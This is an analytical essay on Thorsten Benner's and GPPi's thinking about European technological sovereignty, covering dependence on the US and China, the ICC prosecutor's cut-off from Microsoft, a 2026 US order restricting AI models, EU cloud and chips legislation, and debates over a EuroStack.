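Die Zeit asked Benner how long Trump and Musk would put up with each other. He expected Trump to prevail if they fell out. He said that nobody at Trump's court could be bigger than Trump, and that a president in his second term had a lot of freedom. Musk needed government contracts and favourable regulation more than Trump needed Musk.

They did fall out in 2025, after Musk called Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination". Congress passed the bill anyway and Trump signed it that July, so Benner was right about who would win. But the break did not last. On 24 September 2026, the day the Justice Department announced its support for X, Musk attended a state dinner at the White House. The department had now stepped in for one of his companies twice in three months, ABC News reported. In July it had moved to intervene in a lawsuit over gas turbines at a data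 centre of his AI company, xAI.

This complicates Benner's plan to target Musk's business interests. If Musk depends on the US government, it can also protect him, and a European case against one of his companies becomes a dispute with Washington.

### How far Benner still sought cooperation with Washington

Benner wrote only a little about Musk that winter and more about China, on which he wanted to work with Trump. In "Europe Is Ready to Team Up on China—if Trump Is", published in *Foreign Policy* on 30 December 2024, Benner, Jakob Hensing and Florian Klumpp warned that a trade war between the US and the EU could wreck a joint effort against China. In a passage quoted by IIP, they also criticised Europeans for never fully supporting the main American aim of slowing China's military modernisation by restricting its access to advanced technology. In a second article, on 10 January, the three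 urged European leaders to negotiate with Trump quickly, according to GPPi's summary.

Some American critics see European technological sovereignty as an obstacle to that kind of cooperation. *Brussels’ Strategic Choice* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls it "beyond bizarre" for Europe to seek sovereignty from the United States, arguing that China will dominate unless the Western democracies work together. Benner shared much of this worry about China. But the argument depends on Washington wanting a partner, and even ITIF complains that Trump treats Europe much like China on trade.

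Three days after Trump's inauguration, Benner set out his general approach in Handelsblatt's *Looking in the Mirror in Times of Trump* (2025). He wrote that Trump was no aberration and that no second Joe Biden would restore the old alliance. Europe should negotiate with Trump wherever possible and organise with like-minded governments against him where necessary. In defence, he proposed a ten-year transition agreed with the US. It would set clear benchmarks for European investment in the "critical enablers" that America now provides, a term that usually covers reconnaissance, air transport and satellite communications.

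The column calls for a German National Security Council centred on economic security and technology, but does not mention X or Starlink. A commentary of 28 January, with a German title about the US having issued the post-war order's death certificate, appears to be a version of the same text. In a podcast that GPPi lists for that day, Benner discussed how Europe could avoid being crushed between the great powers and why Musk might become a security risk for the United States itself.

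Two of Benner's demands could therefore conflict, because a ten-year defence transition needs American goodwill and firm action against X was likely to reduce it. He did not say which should come first if Trump made Europe choose. He also wanted to reduce dependence on Musk for satellites "rapidly", but was ready to rely on the American military for another decade, although armies need satellite links too.

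## From February 2025 to December 2026: technological sovereignty as a task for foreign policy

Between January and mid-February 2025, Benner's concern shifted from one businessman with a platform and access to the White House to the White House itself. At the Munich Security Conference in February, US Vice-President JD Vance attacked the exclusion of far-right parties from power. Three days later Benner wrote that the US wanted the AfD to help govern Germany, and that outrage was again not enough.

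GPPi's *Publications by Thorsten Benner* lists 20 articles, interviews and appearances between early February and mid-April 2025. Most are about tariffs, defence or nuclear weapons. Technology comes up mainly in his proposal for a German National Security Council. His later articles for the journal Internationale Politik are mostly about China and raw materials. None of his texts found so far from these two years is mainly about cloud computing, AI or online platforms, but his essays on trade and alliances make an argument about dependence that covers the US as well as China.

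### Dependence as a means of blackmail

The fullest version of this argument is *Germany Needs to Rethink Competitiveness for a Hostile World*, published in April (Benner and Hensing, 2025). Friedrich Merz, soon to become chancellor, had promised to judge every decision by whether it made German industry more competitive. Benner and Hensing replied that his recipe of lower costs and fewer rules belonged to a world with open export markets. They argued that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were now "ruthlessly weaponizing dependencies", using what other countries needed from them to extract concessions, and that Trump also wanted to "neutralize the EU as a regulatory player" that might threaten American technology companies.

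That last point links Europe's dependence to Benner's January demand for strict enforcement against X. If Washington can threaten Europe's exports or access to technology, it can also use those threats to deter Europe from enforcing the DSA.

Benner and Jakob Hensing, GPPi's head of political economy, wanted Germany to aim for *Systemwettbewerbsfähigkeit*, the ability to compete with rival economic systems. They argued that European leaders should agree on a list of industries to keep on the continent and protect them with tariffs, regulation and "Made in EU" rules, which could also cover a group of trusted allies. The EU should be ready to use its anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law that lets it retaliate against economic blackmail, for instance by restricting access to its market. It should also identify and reduce its critical dependencies on both China and the US.

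They accepted that Europe could not get rid of every dependency, so they argued that it should also build up "strategic indispensability", meaning strengths in technological niches that give it political leverage. They gave no example, but ASML's chipmaking machines fit the description. If the US needs something that only Europe makes, it has more to lose by cutting Europe off. This deterrent is cheaper than replacing every American product, but Europe has to be willing to use it.

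Benner and Hensing also argued that the state has to act because private and public interests often diverge, so appeals to business are not enough. They were writing about raw materials, but the reasoning also applies to cloud computing. A company that picks the cheapest American provider keeps all the savings, while its choice increases the whole economy's risk of being cut off.

In March 2025 Benner argued that Europe had many options against Trump in a tariff war and that Brussels was well prepared. In July the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports and did not use its anti-coercion instrument. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the deal was also about security and Ukraine. Benner was right that the EU had the tools, but he underestimated how much its military dependence would discourage it from using them.

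### Middle powers and their limits

In a speech in Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers (influential states that are not superpowers) to band together against abusive great powers. In *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026), published in Internationale Politik, Benner called the speech the best on the subject by any Western head of government so far. He agreed with Carney that the old order would not return after Trump.

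His account of that order helps explain why dependence on America had worried him so little before. He wrote that the US had offered its allies "an unbeatable deal", with protection and open markets, and that they could oppose the Iraq War without fearing the consequences. Allies in that position had little reason to worry about relying on American software.

Benner advised middle powers to respond to the new situation by first reducing their vulnerabilities. "Only a country that cannot be easily blackmailed can confidently chart its own path", he wrote. He said Germany and Europe had to defend the continent independently and drastically cut their dependence on China for supply chains and raw materials. He did not mention American cloud services, AI or satellites.

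He had reasons to put China first. *Germany's China Shock* (Benner, Hensing and Klumpp, 2026) reported a record German trade deficit with China of €87 billion for 2025, €20 billion more than the year before. But the omission matters, because Besch and Varma, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expect that technological dependence "may overtake security" as America's greatest leverage over Europe. If so, Europe could complete both of Benner's tasks and the US could still blackmail it easily.

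Benner was also sceptical about the coalition. He wrote that Carney's idea, taken to its conclusion, would require middle powers to help any member that a great power tried to coerce. Europeans and Canadians, for example, would have had to show "clear and measurable solidarity" with Japan when China punished it over its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. He thought such a mechanism desirable but a long way off, because middle powers differ so much and hesitate to upset the great powers. Carney had just been to Beijing to court Xi, and the British and German leaders were about to follow.

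### GPPi's project on technological sovereignty

GPPi began a one-year project that same January. According to GPPi's *Toward Technological Sovereignty*, the German Foreign Office funds the project, and the team is Benner, Hensing and research fellow Florian Klumpp.

GPPi argues that "de-risking" and "technological sovereignty" have become common terms but have not led to a coherent strategy, and that Germany and Europe still lack clear priorities and convincing ideas for managing their dependencies in many fields of technology. The project covers biotechnology and quantum technology as well as AI. It aims to define technological sovereignty more precisely, a concept Benner had criticised as vague eleven years earlier, and to work out what follows for foreign policy. Its main themes are cooperation with middle powers, "including the United Kingdom, India and Brazil", and the changing relationship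 with the US.

In 2015 Benner named Brazil as Europe's natural partner and hoped to win over India and Indonesia. The list still includes Brazil and India, but Indonesia is gone and Britain, which was in the EU in 2015, has been added. The alliance's purpose has changed more than its proposed members. In 2015 it was meant to defend a free internet, so partners needed good laws. Partners in technological sovereignty need something to contribute, such as engineers, chip designs, customers or a willingness to stand up to Washington.

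Britain has strong AI research, and India and Brazil run instant-payment systems that work without American card companies, but none of the three has a cloud provider on the scale of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Cooperation could give European suppliers more customers and common standards, but in the short run it would do little for a ministry that lost access to its cloud services. India's conflict with Pakistan is a further risk. After the 2025 terrorist attacks in Kashmir, Benner warned in IP Quarterly that it might escalate into war, though he recommended that Europe keep up its pragmatic approach to Delhi.

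Others have reached similar conclusions. *Digitale Außenpolitik* (2026), published by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the foundation close to the German Greens, calls for common standards with middle powers and countries in the Global South. Alemanno's *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* (2026) defines sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies, shape their terms and act with partners "when those terms are threatened". This definition is more precise than most because it specifies a role for partners. It also depends on the solidarity that Benner considered a long way off.

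GPPi planned to hold meetings with the partner countries and to bring together officials, companies and researchers in Berlin. As of June 2026, the project's page listed no papers. GPPi's overview, *Economic Security & Critical Technologies*, includes several recent pieces on AI but doesn't name their authors or assign them to the project. It also discloses that Microsoft helped fund an earlier GPPi fellowship programme on technology. The Foreign Office has its own interest in the project, because treating technology as a matter for diplomacy gives diplomats a larger role.

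### The prosecutor's mailbox and the AI order

After two cut-offs, Europeans no longer saw coercion through technology as merely hypothetical. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

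Microsoft disputes part of this, saying that it never ceased or suspended its services to the court and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The accounts differ over who cut Khan off and how, but in both he lost the service. Critics who say Microsoft switched off the court are exaggerating.

Once the US puts a person on its sanctions list, American companies may not provide services to that person without a licence, and they face heavy penalties if they do. Microsoft's promise to fight any order to suspend its European cloud operations is of little use here, because the sanctions apply without such an order. In October 2025 Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. An organisation can run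 open-source software on servers it chooses, so the supplier can't withdraw it remotely.

The June 2026 order against foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took both models offline for 18 days, worked differently. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, it began with a warning from Amazon's head, Andy Jassy, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. The German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2026) reported that in March a federal judge had temporarily blocked the Pentagon from treating the company as a supply chain risk.

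Washington was therefore not trying to extract anything from Europe, so the case does not fit Benner and Hensing's picture of dependence as a tool for blackmail. It is still worrying, because a dispute among an American company, its business partner and the US government took a service away from Europeans who had no part in it. Indispensability would not have deterred this, since a government that isn't thinking about Europe isn't weighing Europe's possible retaliation, but a second supplier would have helped.

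The timing made the order more alarming. Days earlier, a group of AI researchers had published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe declines because it fails to compete in advanced AI. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, they had expected the US to restrict foreign access to the best models in 2029.

Companies can withhold products too. Apple kept its upgraded Siri assistant out of the EU at launch and blamed the DMA, which requires it to open its systems to competitors. The Commission replied that the law did not stop Apple from launching anything, and said it had rejected Apple's request for an 18-month exemption. Although losing a voice assistant is a minor inconvenience, the dispute shows how a company can use its customers' annoyance to put pressure on a regulator.

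### The Tech Sovereignty Package

The Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package in early June, before the order. The package has four parts: the Cloud and AI Development Act, a second Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for digital technology and AI in the energy sector. It is meant to expand Europe's data centres, increase chip production and reduce reliance on non-EU suppliers.

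The cloud act contains the most direct answer to a cut-off. It would sort cloud and AI systems into four levels according to how secure and how independent of foreign control they are. The aim is to prevent any supplier from having a "kill switch" over sensitive work by European public bodies. This would address a case like Khan's at a European ministry, but would do much less for a private manufacturer that keeps all its files with Amazon.

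The German Marshall Fund points out that the approach resembles the one many experts had long recommended for dealing with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, except that Europe is now applying it to the US. Benner and Hensing had drawn the same parallel in April 2025, when they mentioned critical dependencies on China and the US in one sentence.

The two acts are still proposals. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a common text, which usually takes more than a year, and there is no sign that either act had become law by early December 2026. The German Marshall Fund expects many of the provisions to take effect after Trump has left office. That weakens the package as a response to Trump, but not as a response to the lasting change in American policy that Benner and Carney both expect.

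Member states also disagree about how far to favour European suppliers. France is the strongest advocate of "Buy European" rules, while others are more critical, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The path to digital autonomy*. Project Syndicate's *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty* calls the Commission's package a step in the right direction but predicts it will fall short unless the EU also curbs market concentration. This is a serious objection for cloud computing, where European providers tripled their revenue and still lost market share. In *Digitale Souveränität*, Blankertz (2026) goes further and argues that the EU's plans copy Trump's belief in the right of the strongest and even deepen dependence. She wants Europe to develop technology for the common good instead, in solidarity with others.

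### Building a EuroStack

Supporters of a "EuroStack" want Europe to have its own suppliers at every layer, from chips and cloud to AI and applications. Their best argument is that partners can also let Europe down, because an Indian or British supplier still answers to a foreign government. Britain was as helpless as the EU when the US cut off Anthropic's models. If European governments reliably bought from European companies, those companies could grow large enough to compete.

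In a February 2025 report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone estimated the cost at about €300 billion over ten years. The Chamber of Progress, an American lobby group whose backers have included Amazon, Apple and Google, put it at more than €5 trillion. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Bria is a leading campaigner for the EuroStack and the lobby group's backers would lose business to it. The estimates are so far apart that they probably describe different projects, the first to get European alternatives started and the second to replace nearly everything American companies supply.

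A price of €300 billion is too low for full replacement. American cloud providers alone invest about €10 billion a quarter in Europe, which would come to €400 billion over ten years, and cloud is only one of the layers that would need replacing. €300 billion is more plausible for a limited set of alternatives that could keep governments, hospitals and power grids running in an emergency.

Benner has not taken a position on the EuroStack in any signed text found so far. His and Hensing's proposal for "Made in EU" rules is close to the EuroStack's demand for European purchasing, but it has an option to include trusted allies. Under a strict European rule, a British cloud company would lose a German government contract for the same reason as Amazon. With the allied option it could compete, and Europe could offer Britain, India or Brazil something concrete in return for their cooperation. However,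 Europe would have less control over the supplier. GPPi's project description contains no estimate of what its partnerships would cost or save.

### Managed interdependence with the US

The German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank that promotes transatlantic cooperation, wants Europe and the US to keep their technological ties while limiting the risks. Its *TransatlanTech Insider* summarises a paper by Sharinee Jagtiani and Dylan Welch, who call this "managed interdependence". They argue that separating the two economies' technology would harm both, because each side would spend money on recreating what the other already has instead of on new inventions, and companies would lose the large market that pays for their research. The summary gives no figure for these losses, so readers can't compare them with the cost of a EuroStack.

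Jagtiani and Welch also reject the comparison between America and China. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, the line between state and business is blurred, and there is no meaningful way to challenge the authorities. The German Marshall Fund's news from that month supports their last point, because Anthropic had just won its injunction against the Pentagon. The June order weakens their case, because a European customer who needs a service today gains little from a court ruling months later.

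GPPi is closer to this camp than its emphasis on middle powers suggests. In March 2026 it held a closed-door discussion on technological sovereignty in Berlin with the German Marshall Fund, at which Hensing and Klumpp spoke. "European AI sovereignty: why the path leads through the US" (title translated from German), a commentary listed in GPPi's overview, argues that Europe's most realistic way to gain room for manoeuvre is, paradoxically, to build reliable relationships with the leading American AI companies while also backing its own strengths. The overview does not show whether Benner agrees.

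The argument for managed interdependence is strongest for the most advanced AI, where Europe has only one serious contender and would fall behind if it gave up American models. But the United States would have to help manage that interdependence, and another article in the overview describes American policy as spreading its technology "across the entire AI stack" and keeping other countries from turning to rivals. The June order also showed that a good relationship with a company does not protect against that company's government.
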